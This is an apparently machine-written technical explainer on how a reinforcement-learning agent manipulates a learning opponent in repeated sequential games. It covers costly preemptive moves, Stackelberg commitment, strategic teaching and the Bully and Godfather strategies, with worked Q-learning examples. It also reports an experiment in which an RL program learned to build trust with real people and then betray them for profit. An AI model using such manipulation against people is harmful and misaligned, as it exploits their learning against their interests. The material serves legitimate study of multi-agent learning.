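# How a reinforcement-learning agent manipulates a learning opponent through costly preemptive moves in sequential games

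## Game trees, learning opponents and a worked example

An agent can use costly preemptive moves to manipulate a learning opponent when the two play a turn-based game repeatedly. The opponent adjusts its choices according to the payoffs it has received so far. The agent is a reinforcement-learning program, so it learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When the opponent heads towards an outcome that is bad for the agent, the agent ends the game early with a move that hurts both players. If the tactic works, the opponent learns to avoid that path, and the agent collects more reward than it would by choosing the move with the highest payoff each time.

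The tactic has no settled name. Economists have studied related tactics as reputation and strategic teaching, which means playing to change what others expect. Computer scientists study them as opponent shaping, a family of learning methods that account for how one player's behaviour changes another player's learning. Both groups build on the theory of sequential games, and a small game of this kind can illustrate the tactic.

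### Games written as trees

Game theorists represent a game with ordered moves as a tree and call it an extensive-form game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the tree starts from a single branching point. At each branching point, or node, one player has to act, and each branch leading out of the node is a move open to that player. Some trees also have nodes where chance decides, as when a dealer shuffles cards. Every path through the tree ends with a payoff for each player. One run from the first move to the payoffs is a round.

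A full description of the game must also state what each player can observe. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to follow the same plan at all of them. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a tree in which chance flips a coin and a player scores 1 for naming the side that came up. If the player sees the coin, it has two information sets of one node each and can score 1 every time. If it does not, both nodes are in one information set and the player averages 0.5 whatever it does. A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, as in chess but not poker.

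A strategy is a plan that specifies a move for every node where it is the player's turn, including nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, note that this is more than one would expect of a plan, so they also use reduced strategies, which omit those ruled-out nodes. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given the other player's strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

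### The example and its two equilibria

The following game and its payoffs are invented for illustration. The players are two firms, the agent and its opponent. The opponent first chooses whether to hold back from a new market or advance into it. If it advances, the agent can either preempt by spoiling the market, at some cost to itself, or allow the advance. If the agent allows it, the opponent makes the final choice, either taking the market or leaving it half entered. Both players see every move.

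| Path through the tree | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Opponent plays Advance, agent plays Preempt | 1 | 0 |
| Opponent plays Advance, agent plays Allow, opponent plays Take | 2 | 4 |
| Opponent plays Advance, agent plays Allow, opponent plays Leave | 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers the opponent to hold back, which gives the agent a payoff of 4. The opponent most prefers to advance and take, which gives the opponent 4 and the agent only 2.

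Backward induction solves such a tree from its endings upward. Apt and Simon's version takes a node whose branches all lead directly to endings, selects the branch with the highest payoff for the player moving there, and replaces the node with an ending that has that branch's payoffs. It repeats this step on the smaller tree until only the starting point remains. In this example, the opponent's last choice is between Take, which gives it 4, and Leave, which gives it 1. It chooses Take, so the payoffs (2, 4), with the agent's listed first, move up one level. The agent then compares 1 from Preempt with 2 from Allow and chooses Allow. At the top, the opponent compares 3 from Hold back with 4 from Advance and chooses Advance. The resulting play is Advance, Allow, Take, with payoffs (2, 4).

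The strategies behind this path remain best responses to each other from every node of the tree onward. Such a pair is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept Apt and Simon credit to Reinhard Selten. They show that backward induction finds all such equilibria of a finite tree, and that there is exactly one if the player moving at each node has a different payoff at every ending below it. The example meets this condition because no player has the same payoff at two endings.

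A game can have more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium when a player's payoffs tie. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 units, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. A responder offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and Apt and Simon find two subgame-perfect equilibria, one in which the proposer keeps 100 units and one in which the proposer keeps 99. They caution that people in experiments often follow neither a Nash equilibrium nor a subgame-perfect one, so backward induction is a poor guide to how people actually play.

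The example has another Nash equilibrium, which backward induction eliminates. One can find it by pairing each of the agent's two strategies with each of the opponent's three reduced strategies.

| | Hold back | Advance, then Take | Advance, then Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Allow | (4, 3) | (2, 4) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the agent plans to preempt and the opponent holds back. The opponent gets 3 and would get 0 by advancing, so it has no reason to change. The agent gets 4 under either of its plans, because it never gets to move when the opponent holds back. Preempt with Hold back is therefore a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (4, 3), which gives the agent twice as much as the backward-induction result.

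It is not subgame perfect. *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) states the requirement that no player can gain by deviating, even in positions that play reaches with probability zero. When the opponent holds back, play never reaches the agent's node. If the opponent did advance, the agent would get 1 by preempting and 2 by allowing the advance, so carrying out its plan would lower its payoff by 1. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat. An opponent that knew the agent's payoffs and expected it to maximise them would advance anyway.

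*Extensive-Form Games* (Procaccia, 2026) uses a Cold War teaching example with the same structure. The United States can ignore a provocation, which gives payoffs of (0, 2) to the United States and the Soviet Union, or respond to it. If it responds, the Soviet Union either compromises, for (2, 1), or starts a nuclear war, for (-109, -109). Ignoring the provocation is a best response to the threat of war, yet the Soviet Union would lose 110 by carrying out the threat. Procaccia adds that a player can sometimes raise its equilibrium payoff by eliminating its own options. If the Soviet Union could not compromise, the United States would ignore the provocation and the Soviet Union would get 2 instead of 1. Deleting Allow from the example has the same effect, because the opponent would hold back and the agent's payoff would rise from 2 to 4. Nuclear war is too destructive for a country to show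 its willingness to fight one by doing so repeatedly, but an agent that gives up only 1 per round can preempt many times, provided that there are further rounds in which to profit.

### An opponent that learns

Backward induction relies on strong assumptions about the players. Apt and Simon assume that each player maximises its own payoff and that both have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality, meaning that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They also discuss the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that common knowledge of rationality guarantees the backward-induction outcome in games without ties of the kind described above. A learning program may start with none of this knowledge. It may not know the shape of the tree, let alone the agent's payoffs, and has to learn from experience which moves give it higher payoffs.

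Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to do so. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) credits the method to Watkins and Dayan, who published it in 1992. The learner keeps a number for each move at each node, its current estimate of what the move is worth, and revises the number each time it makes the move. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the revision as

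$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here *s* is the position in which the learner acted, *a* is its move, *r* is the payoff it received, and *s′* is the next position in which it has to act. The term with the maximum is the estimated value of the best move available in *s′*. The discount factor γ sets how much later payoffs count. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest evidence, and the learning rate α, also called the step size, is the weight on the evidence.

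Suppose an opponent has a learning rate of 0.25 and an initial estimate of 0 for the move Take. The first time it plays Take, it receives 4, and its estimate rises by a quarter of the difference between 0 and 4, to 1. The second time, the estimate rises by a quarter of the remaining difference, to 1.75. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate would jump to 4 immediately, but it would always reflect only the opponent's most recent experience of the move.

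The opponent in the example keeps four estimates, one each for Hold back, Advance, Take and Leave. Hold back, Take and Leave end the round, so the bracket in the formula contains only the payoff. For Advance, the bracket depends on the agent's reply. If the agent allows the advance, the opponent has received nothing yet but still has its last choice to make, so with γ set to 1 the bracket contains the larger of its estimates for Take and Leave. If the agent preempts, the round ends and the bracket contains 0. The tactic works through the effect of the agent's replies on the opponent's estimate for Advance.

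A learner that always made the move with the highest estimate could settle too early, since it would never discover that a neglected move has a higher payoff. It therefore needs to explore by occasionally choosing a move that currently looks worse. A common rule is to pick a random move with a small probability ε and the best-looking move otherwise. *Beyond Human Intervention* describes the usual practice of exploring a lot at first and less later. Exploration forgoes some payoffs, and in games it can also hinder learning. If all players always move at random, none of them can learn a strategy that depends on how the others react. The designer also chooses the starting conditions. In *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026), two Q-learners play each other with ε starting at 1 in one run and at 0.02 in others, and with estimates that start either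 at zero or at values matching a particular strategy.

Zhang and colleagues note that Q-learning finds the correct values in a finite problem under certain conditions on the learning rate. The learner must also keep trying every move, and its environment must not change. If the agent in the example always allows, the opponent would come to value Take at 4 and Advance at 4, and would advance. It would reach the backward-induction outcome without having seen the tree. If the agent always preempts, the opponent would come to value Advance at 0 and Hold back at 3, and would hold back. The opponent's calculation does not use the agent's payoffs. A player who reasons about whether preempting is in the agent's interest would find the threat non-credible, but a learner that only averages its own payoffs does not consider that question.

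Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner in a game faces an ordinary single-player problem only while the other players keep their behaviour fixed, which is no longer the case once they are learning too. Zhang and colleagues call this difficulty non-stationarity, and report that learners who ignore it may fail to converge, although they often do well enough in practice. An opponent that ignores non-stationarity treats the agent as part of its environment, so it cannot represent the possibility that the agent is preempting now to change the opponent's later behaviour.

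Repetition gives the agent a reason to do that. Every round has the same tree, moves and payoffs, but the opponent carries its estimates over. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates this with a simple game played with stones. Every game begins with the same stones, but the opponent remembers earlier games, and each visit to a position lowers its chance of making a mistake there. A strategy that exploits the opponent's errors therefore becomes less effective with use, and its past wins can overstate its chance of winning the next game. In the stone game this learning is an unwelcome side effect of playing, whereas an agent preempts so that the opponent will learn from it. The agent gives up 1 in the current round and then receives 4, instead of the 2 from ordinary play, in each later round in which the opponent holds back.

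### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

Game theory has a benchmark for how much a player could gain from being predictable. A player commits when it fixes a strategy that it cannot revise and that the other player knows before choosing its own. The player who commits is the leader, and the other is the follower. These terms refer to the order in which the players settle their strategies. In the example, the opponent moves first in every round, but the agent can still be the leader by fixing beforehand how it will reply to Advance.

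The most that a leader can get in this way is its Stackelberg value, which Garrido-Merchán defines as

$$\max_{\pi_1}\ \max_{\pi_2 \in BR_2(\pi_1)} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The leader considers each strategy π₁ it might commit to, works out the follower's best responses BR₂(π₁), and picks the strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff u₁. If the follower has several equally good responses, this version of the definition assumes that it chooses the one that is best for the leader.

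If the agent commits to Allow, the opponent advances and takes, and the agent gets 2. If it commits to Preempt, the opponent holds back and the agent gets 4. No outcome in the tree gives the agent more, so its Stackelberg value is 4. The agent does not need to preempt every time. If it commits to preempting with probability *q*, the opponent gets 4(1 − *q*) on average by advancing and then taking, and 3 by holding back, so the opponent prefers to hold back when *q* exceeds one quarter. This threshold applies to an opponent that knows *q* and calculates with it. An opponent that estimates the value of Advance from a few recent rounds may respond quite differently to the same *q*.

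In other games a leader gets strictly more by randomising. Procaccia gives one in which the row player gets 1 at the only equilibrium outcome of simultaneous play, and 2 by committing to the row it would otherwise never choose. Committing to an even mixture of the two rows gives it 2.5, if the follower breaks the tie in the row player's favour. Garrido-Merchán analyses the same game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs and concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic strategies captures none of the gain. That conclusion is wrong, because by the formula in the same example the leader gets 3 from committing to the second row, against 2 at equilibrium. In the example tree, deterministic commitment captures all of the gain available from commitment.

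Garrido-Merchán is more convincing in arguing that the follower must observe the commitment, because a player whose strategy is hidden cannot act as a Stackelberg leader. A Q-learning opponent observes only the payoff from each round, not the agent's strategy, and it gets evidence of how the agent replies only in rounds when it advances. The agent therefore has to demonstrate its commitment by preempting repeatedly, and it loses 1 each time it provides this evidence. The Stackelberg value is thus what the agent can hope to earn per round after the opponent has learned to expect preemption, before subtracting the losses from teaching it.

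### The meaning of manipulation

Manipulating an opponent here means choosing moves for their effect on what the opponent learns. The word doesn't necessarily imply deception or harm, and computer scientists already use it for interference with a learning process. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies security games, in which a defender commits to a way of protecting its targets and an attacker responds. A defender that does not know the attacker's payoffs can try to learn the best commitment by watching how the attacker responds to different ones, but Gan and colleagues show that the attacker can easily prevent this by responding untruthfully. The defender then normally learns its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case outcome, which it could have computed without any information about the attacker.

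A successful agent likewise drives the opponent in the example to its maximin strategy. That strategy is to hold back, which guarantees the opponent 3, whereas advancing can leave it with 0. The deception is harder to find here than in Gan and colleagues' model, where the defender infers the attacker's payoffs and false responses mislead it. A Q-learner doesn't infer the agent's payoffs, and its estimate that advancing yields a low payoff is accurate for as long as the agent keeps preempting.

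A narrower definition of manipulation requires harm to the target. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) considers AI systems that learn what people want by observing them, and asks when one system would gain by interfering with someone else's choices. Roughly, Ward says an agent has an influence incentive if the target would have acted differently had the agent not played optimally. Ward calls this a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers the target's utility, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves the target better off.

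This proposal is closer to everyday speech, and it separates cases that most people would want to judge differently. But "lower" needs a point of comparison. Compared with backward induction, the opponent in the example does worse, getting 3 per round instead of 4, and nothing in the rounds in which the agent preempts. In a tree of this shape, a tactic that makes the opponent hold back can never leave it better off. The opponent can always choose to hold back, so if competent play leads it to advance, advancing must give it at least as high a payoff.

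However, an opponent early in its learning may still play badly. Suppose it has not yet discovered Take and leaves every time the agent allows it to advance. It then earns 1 per round, and an agent that teaches it to hold back raises its payoff to 3. On Ward's definition, an agent making the same moves would have an incentive to cooperate if we compare this payoff with what the opponent earns now, but an incentive to manipulate if we compare it with what the opponent would have earned after learning to take.

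There is also some experimental reason to separate how the mechanism works from whether its use is good or bad. *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple choice tasks, trained reinforcement-learning programs to steer that network, and then had the programs play against real people. A program with a selfish objective learned to build up trust and betray it for profit. Another program was rewarded for fairness and guided its human partners to equal outcomes.

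## How a costly move changes what the opponent learns

When the opponent advances, the agent preempts and accepts a lower payoff in that round. The opponent also gets a low payoff, so it lowers its estimate for Advance. After enough such rounds, that estimate falls below its estimate for Hold back, and the opponent switches. From then on, the agent gets the higher payoff that comes from the opponent holding back. Whether the tactic is worthwhile depends largely on how many rounds the agent has to preempt before the switch.

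### The example round by round

Suppose the agent in the example game has always let the opponent advance. The opponent estimates the value of Advance at 4 and Hold back at 3. Its step size is 0.1, and it no longer explores. The agent now starts to preempt every advance. The game and these starting values are invented.

The opponent receives 0 in a preempted round, so each preemption lowers its estimate for Advance by 10%. The last column compares the agent's total so far with the total it would have earned by always allowing, at 2 per round.

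| Round | Estimate for Advance before the round | Play | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Agent's total compared with always allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Advance, Preempt | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | Advance, Preempt | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3.24 | Advance, Preempt | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 2.916 | Hold back | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.916 | Hold back | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The opponent switches after the third preemption, when its estimate for Advance drops below 3. By then the agent has given up 3, but it earns 2 more in each later round and is ahead after two of them. Over 100 rounds, the agent earns 391 instead of 200, while the opponent earns 291 instead of 400.

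The opponent's estimate for Take stays at 4 throughout, because preempting ends the round before the opponent can take anything. The opponent still thinks the market is worth as much as before, and has learned only that advancing no longer gets it there. After the switch, it stops collecting evidence about Advance, so its estimate for Advance stays at 2.916 unless it starts exploring again.

The opponent learns more slowly if the agent preempts only some of the time. Suppose the agent alternates, preempting in the first round and allowing the advance in the second. Each time it allows the advance, the opponent's estimate moves a tenth of the way back towards 4. The opponent then switches after seven rounds instead of three. The agent preempts in four of those seven rounds, so it gives up 4 instead of 3 and also waits longer for the gain.

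### How many costly rounds the agent needs

The same calculation works for other payoffs and step sizes. Let *V* be the opponent's estimate for Advance when the agent starts to preempt, *H* its estimate for Hold back, and *p* the payoff it receives when the agent preempts. Each preemption shrinks the distance between the estimate and *p* by the factor 1 − α. After *n* preemptions in a row, the estimate is

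$$Q_n = p + (1-\alpha)^n\,(V-p)$$

The opponent switches once this value is below *H*. For a step size between 0 and 1, the number of costly rounds is the smallest whole number *n* for which

$$n > \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{V-p}{H-p}\right)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example, the numerator is the logarithm of 4/3, about 0.288, and the denominator is about 0.105. The result is 2.73, so the agent needs three rounds. With a step size of 0.01, the denominator is about a tenth as large, and the agent needs 29 rounds.

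Other learners have no fixed step size. *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000) studies a player in a game tree who assigns a value to each of its moves and, after each round, revises only the values of the moves it just made. Under the paper's averaging rule, a move's value is the player's average payoff over all earlier rounds in which it made that move. Suppose such an opponent has advanced 100 times and received 4 each time. If it receives 0 each time it is preempted, its average after *n* preemptions is 400/(100 + *n*), which first drops below 3 when *n* is 34.

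For an averaging opponent with *m* earlier rounds at *V*, the condition is

$$n > m\,\frac{V-H}{H-p}$$

In the example, an averaging opponent switches once the number of preemptions exceeds a third of the number of earlier advances. An opponent that has advanced three times switches after two preemptions, and one that has advanced 1,000 times switches after 334. The agent should therefore start preempting early against an averaging opponent. Against an opponent that learns with a fixed step size, the number of earlier advances makes no difference once the estimate for Advance has settled at 4.

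The averaging opponent switches when the agent has preempted more than a quarter of its advances, the same threshold as for a committed agent that preempts at random. An opponent with a step size of 0.1 gives more weight to recent rounds and switches after three preemptions in a row, however many times the agent let it advance before.

Jehiel and Samet also describe a memoryless rule, under which the latest payoff replaces the old value. This has the same effect here as a step size of 1, and a single preemption is enough.

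| Opponent | Costly rounds before the switch | Further rounds until the agent is ahead | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, or step size 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Step size 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Step size 0.01 | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Average of all payoffs, 100 earlier rounds at 4 | 34 | 18 | 52 |

The agent loses 1 in each round where it makes the preemptive move and gains 2 in each later round, so it gains overall only if there are more than half as many later rounds as preemptive ones. An agent that gives less weight to later payoffs needs more later rounds. If the game ends after 40 rounds, the tactic produces a net gain against the opponent with a step size of 0.1 but not against the one with a step size of 0.01.

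Jehiel and Samet prove that a player who uses the averaging rule and explores a little will in the long run average close to its maximin payoff or better, whatever the other players do. The opponent's maximin payoff in the example is 3, so the agent can push the opponent's average down to 3 but cannot keep it much lower indefinitely. Jehiel and Samet also prove that if all players use this rule in a game with a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, and explore little enough, their play eventually comes close to that equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium is Advance, Allow, Take, so an agent that only averaged the payoffs of its own moves would end up allowing the advance. To profit from preempting, the agent has to consider how its moves affect the opponent's later choices.

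### When preempting cannot change the opponent's choice

The formula works only if *p*, the payoff the opponent gets when the agent preempts, is below *H*, the opponent's estimate for Hold back. Preempting moves the opponent's estimate for Advance towards *p* but never past it. If *p* is at least as high as *H*, the estimate for Advance will stay above *H* no matter how often the agent preempts.

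The opponent also takes longer to learn as *p* approaches *H*. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs three rounds if preempting leaves the opponent with 0, seven if the opponent gets 2, and 23 if it gets 2.9. If the opponent gets 3, its estimate for Advance approaches 3 but never falls below it, so the agent would keep losing 1 per round without changing the opponent's choice.

The number of preemptions the agent needs depends on the opponent's estimate for Hold back, which may be wrong. If the opponent has rarely held back and still values the move at 1, the agent needs 14 preemptions. If the opponent has never held back and its estimate is still the initial 0, it never switches without exploring, although holding back would give it a reward of 3. The agent can lower the opponent's estimate for Advance, but the opponent must have learned from its own experience that holding back is better.

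### Strategic teaching

Economists study this kind of play as strategic teaching. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) extends experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a model of how people learn in games, to include players who teach. The extended model described and predicted behaviour better than the version in which players only adapt. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho) tests a model in which a long-run player meets a group of short-run players. Some long-run players are myopic, while others anticipate how the short-run players will adjust and teach them in order to raise their own long-run payoff.

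In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015) asks why anyone would adopt a learning rule that others can exploit in this way. He considers uncoupled rules, which may use an opponent's past moves but not its payoffs. Some of these rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game if both players use them. But Schipper proves that no player has an incentive to use such a rule against an opponent that does. By teaching the opponent instead, a player can earn at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff on average across all games, which is strictly more than the rule would give it.

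The Q-learning opponent in the example is also uncoupled, but Schipper's theorem does not cover it directly, because simple Q-learning does not reach an equilibrium in every game. Schipper also finds exceptions where players have an incentive to adopt the kind of rule the theorem covers. These include games that players can solve with one round of eliminating weakly dominated moves, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In these games, each player can choose well without considering what the other will do.

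Teaching can move players toward equilibrium or away from it. Schipper cites an experiment by Hyndman and colleagues in which teaching helped players reach an equilibrium, and several others suggesting that people teach for their own advantage and draw play away from equilibrium. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, explain why a teacher may have to give up some payoff now to earn more over time. When the players' interests partly conflict, an agent that always plays what currently looks best may cause the other player to learn a response that is bad for the agent.

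Most of this work uses games in which both players move at once, but *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, briefly discusses turn-based games. It warns that a player can train a learner into a poor strategy by playing badly, then change its own strategy to exploit the result. The learner may then learn from the player's improved play. The agent in the example does not need to change its strategy this way. It plans to preempt every advance both before and after the switch, and when the opponent holds back, the agent avoids the loss it would take by preempting.

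### A dominated move that teaches

The standard example of strategic teaching in computer science is a small matrix game, which Powers and Shoham call the Stackelberg game in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*. The players move at the same time, one choosing a row and the other a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Down | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |

Down strictly dominates Up because it gives the row player 1 more whichever column the other player picks. A row player that only considers the current round will always choose Down. The column player then learns to choose Left, and the payoffs are (2, 1), with the row player's listed first. If the row player persistently chooses Up instead, the column player may learn to choose Right, which gives (3, 2). Until then, the row player gets 1 per round instead of 2. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) use the same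 game in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* to argue that learning and teaching are inseparable when several learners interact.

How quickly this works depends on the column player. In fictitious play, for example, a player counts the other's past moves and best responds to their frequencies. A column player using this method would switch to Right once Up makes up more than a third of the row player's past moves. After 100 rounds of Down, the row player would have to choose Up 51 times to cause this switch. It loses 1 in each of these rounds and gains 1 in each later one, so it would be ahead after 52 more.

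A Q-learner may never switch to Right. After many rounds against Down, it values Left at 1 and Right at 0. When the row player changes to Up, Left earns the column player 0, so its estimate for Left shrinks towards 0 but never falls below its estimate for Right. The column player has to explore to discover that the reward for Right is now 2. With a step size of 0.1, trying Right once raises its estimate to 0.2, and the column player switches once it has received 0 from Left 16 times. The opponent in the tree doesn't have this difficulty, because it gets 3 from holding back whatever the agent plans to do.

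In the tree, the agent also doesn't have to keep giving up reward once the opponent holds back. The row player does, even after the column player has learned to choose Right. It could get 4 in the current round by choosing Down, but it must give up 1 in every round to keep the column player choosing Right.

In the matrix game, teaching benefits both players, and the learning column player's payoff rises from 1 to 2. In the tree, the learning opponent's payoff falls from 4 to 3. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (2024) points out more generally that manipulation can also benefit the learner, depending on how well the players' objectives align.

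Even in the matrix game, the column player gains from being taught only if the row player gives up some of the payoff it could get. Suppose the row player chooses at random, playing Up just over a third of the time. The column player's best response is still Right. The row player now averages almost 3.67, instead of the 3 it gets by always choosing Up, but the column player averages only about 0.67, less than the 1 it received before any teaching. A row player that maximizes only its own payoff would therefore prefer this mixture to always choosing Up, which benefits both players.

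### Bully and Godfather

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) devised two simple teaching strategies, Bully and Godfather, and tested them against Q-learners. Both are for a leader facing a follower that learns its best response from experience.

An agent using Bully makes the same move in every round. It picks the move that will pay it most after the follower has learned its best response:

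$$i^* = \arg\max_i M_1(i,\,j^*(i)), \qquad j^*(i) = \arg\max_j M_2(i,j)$$

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the leader's and follower's payoffs, and *j*\*(*i*) is the follower's best response to the leader's move *i*. If the follower has several best responses, Littman and Stone recommend assuming the one that is worst for the leader. In the Stackelberg game, Bully chooses Up, because the follower's response gives the leader 3 after Up and 2 after Down. In the example tree, Bully chooses Preempt, so an agent that uses the tactic there is playing Bully.

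Godfather instead offers the follower a deal and punishes it for refusing. It looks for a pair of moves that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, which Littman and Stone call security levels. The agent starts by playing its half of the pair and continues as long as the follower plays the other half. If the follower doesn't, then in the next round the agent makes the move that holds the follower to its security level, even if this leaves the agent with a low payoff. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is a special case.

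In the Stackelberg game, Godfather also aims at (3, 2), the only outcome that gives both players more than their security levels, the payoffs they can guarantee themselves. In the example tree, though, it would not preempt an opponent that advances and then takes. The security levels there are 1 for the agent and 3 for the opponent. Holding back gives the opponent exactly 3, so the only outcome above both levels is the backward-induction result of (2, 4), and Godfather would accept the payoff of 2.

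Littman and Stone ran each strategy against two kinds of Q-learner, both with a step size of 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of a random move. One had no memory of earlier rounds, while the other remembered its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3, to mutual defection, with a payoff of 1. In chicken, each player wants to defect while the other yields, and mutual defection is the worst result for both. The table gives the average payoff of the strategy named at the top of each column.

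| Game and opponent | Same kind of Q-learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, no memory | 2.452 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Chicken, with memory | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no memory | 1.179 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with memory | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |

Chicken is closest to the tactic in the tree. Bully always defects. While the learner also defects, Bully gets 1 per round and could get 1.5 by yielding. The learner eventually yields, and Bully then gets 3.5 per round. Bully's measured payoff is 3.375 because the learner still defects at random in about one round in twenty. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully achieves almost nothing because the learner's best response to any fixed move is to defect. Bully can change a learner's behaviour only if the learner's best response depends on Bully's move.

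These averages cover only the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, so they show what a leader earns once the learner has adapted but leave out most or all of the payoff it gave up to teach the learner. Powers and Shoham's tests have the same limitation because they average only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds. In those tests, Godfather beat their more flexible algorithm in the prisoner's dilemma and in hawk and dove, a game similar to chicken. Powers and Shoham attribute this to Godfather sending a clearer message and waiting longer for the opponent to adapt. Sticking to its strategy in this way lowered Godfather's payoff in a game where it was essential to adapt to the other player.

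A leader's strategy also works only if the opponent adapts to it. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended Bully to random mixtures of moves and tested it on a large collection of games. It did well against learners but finished near the bottom when it played against itself. In a game of chicken, two Bullies both defect forever because neither adapts to the other.

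Godfather's results in the prisoner's dilemma show that the timing of a punishment matters too. Godfather averaged 2.947 against the learner with memory, close to the payoff for full cooperation, but only 1.383 against the learner without memory. It punishes a defection in the following round. A learner that does not remember its previous move cannot connect the punishment with the defection, so it lowers its estimate for whichever move it makes when the punishment comes. In the example tree, the agent preempts in the same round that the opponent advances, so even a learner without memory lowers its estimate for advancing.

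## Where the costly move must sit in the game tree

In the example game, the agent preempts after the opponent has advanced, and the opponent cannot foresee this when it chooses. The tactic depends on this arrangement because a simple learner attributes a payoff to the moves it made in that round. A costly move can therefore lower the opponent's estimate for a choice only if it comes after that choice, or if the opponent chooses without seeing it.

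### When the agent moves too early

Suppose the agent has to act first. It either closes the market, which ends the round, or opens it. If the market is open, the opponent either holds back or advances. This game is also invented and uses the payoffs from the earlier example.

| Path through the tree | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Close | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays Open, opponent plays Hold back | 4 | 3 |
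| Agent plays Open, opponent plays Advance | 2 | 4 |

The opponent has learned to value Advance at 4 and Hold back at 3. The agent closes the market for 100 rounds, giving up 1 each time. The opponent gets 0 each time but never makes a move, so neither estimate changes. When the agent opens the market in round 101, the opponent advances. In the original tree, three preemptions were enough to make the same opponent hold back.

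The agent could instead close the market only in the round after an advance. An opponent that values only the current round would ignore this. But suppose the opponent also values later rounds, discounted by a factor γ per round, and counts a closed round as one in which it earned nothing. Always advancing then earns it 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, while holding back earns it 3 every round, so holding back is better if γ is greater than one third. Littman and Stone's learner had to remember its last move because Godfather punished it a round late. This opponent does not need to, because it makes no move in the closed round that it could mistake for the cause of the loss.

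The conclusion could also be weaker for a learner that uses a neural network. The learners so far store a separate estimate for each move. A network calculates all its estimates from shared weights, so training it on the payoff from one move can also change its estimates for moves elsewhere in the tree.

For example, suppose every round begins with the opponent applying for access, its only move at that point, before the agent closes or opens the market. If the opponent kept a separate estimate for each move, closing the market would lower the value of Apply and leave Advance and Hold back unchanged. Now suppose a simple network estimates the value of each move as *b* + *wx*, where *x* is 1 for bold moves (Apply and Advance) and 0 for cautious ones (Hold back). With *b* at 3 and *w* at 1, the estimates are 4 for Advance and 3 for Hold back. Each closed round trains the estimate for Apply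 towards 0, which lowers both weights. With a step size of 0.1, four closed rounds reduce the estimates to 1.64 for Advance and 1.82 for Hold back. The opponent would now hold back, although it has not reached that choice since the closures began.

The agent cannot count on this. If the network classed Apply as cautious, closing would lower both estimates equally and the opponent would still advance. In the version without an application, the opponent doesn't move in a closed round, so it has no payoff from a move to train on.

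### What the opponent can see before it chooses

The agent can move first and still teach the opponent, as long as the opponent does not see the move. Suppose the agent must decide at the start of each round whether to equip itself to spoil the market, at a cost of 1, and the opponent then chooses without seeing this decision. If the opponent advances against an equipped agent, it gets 0 and lowers its estimate for Advance, as in the original tree. It switches after three such rounds.

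The agent's later profit is smaller, though. In the original tree, it doesn't have to make the costly move when the opponent holds back, so it gets 4. Here it has to equip itself before it knows whether it will need to, so it gets 3. It gains only 1 per round compared with always allowing the advance, and needs four rounds after the switch, instead of two, to come out ahead.

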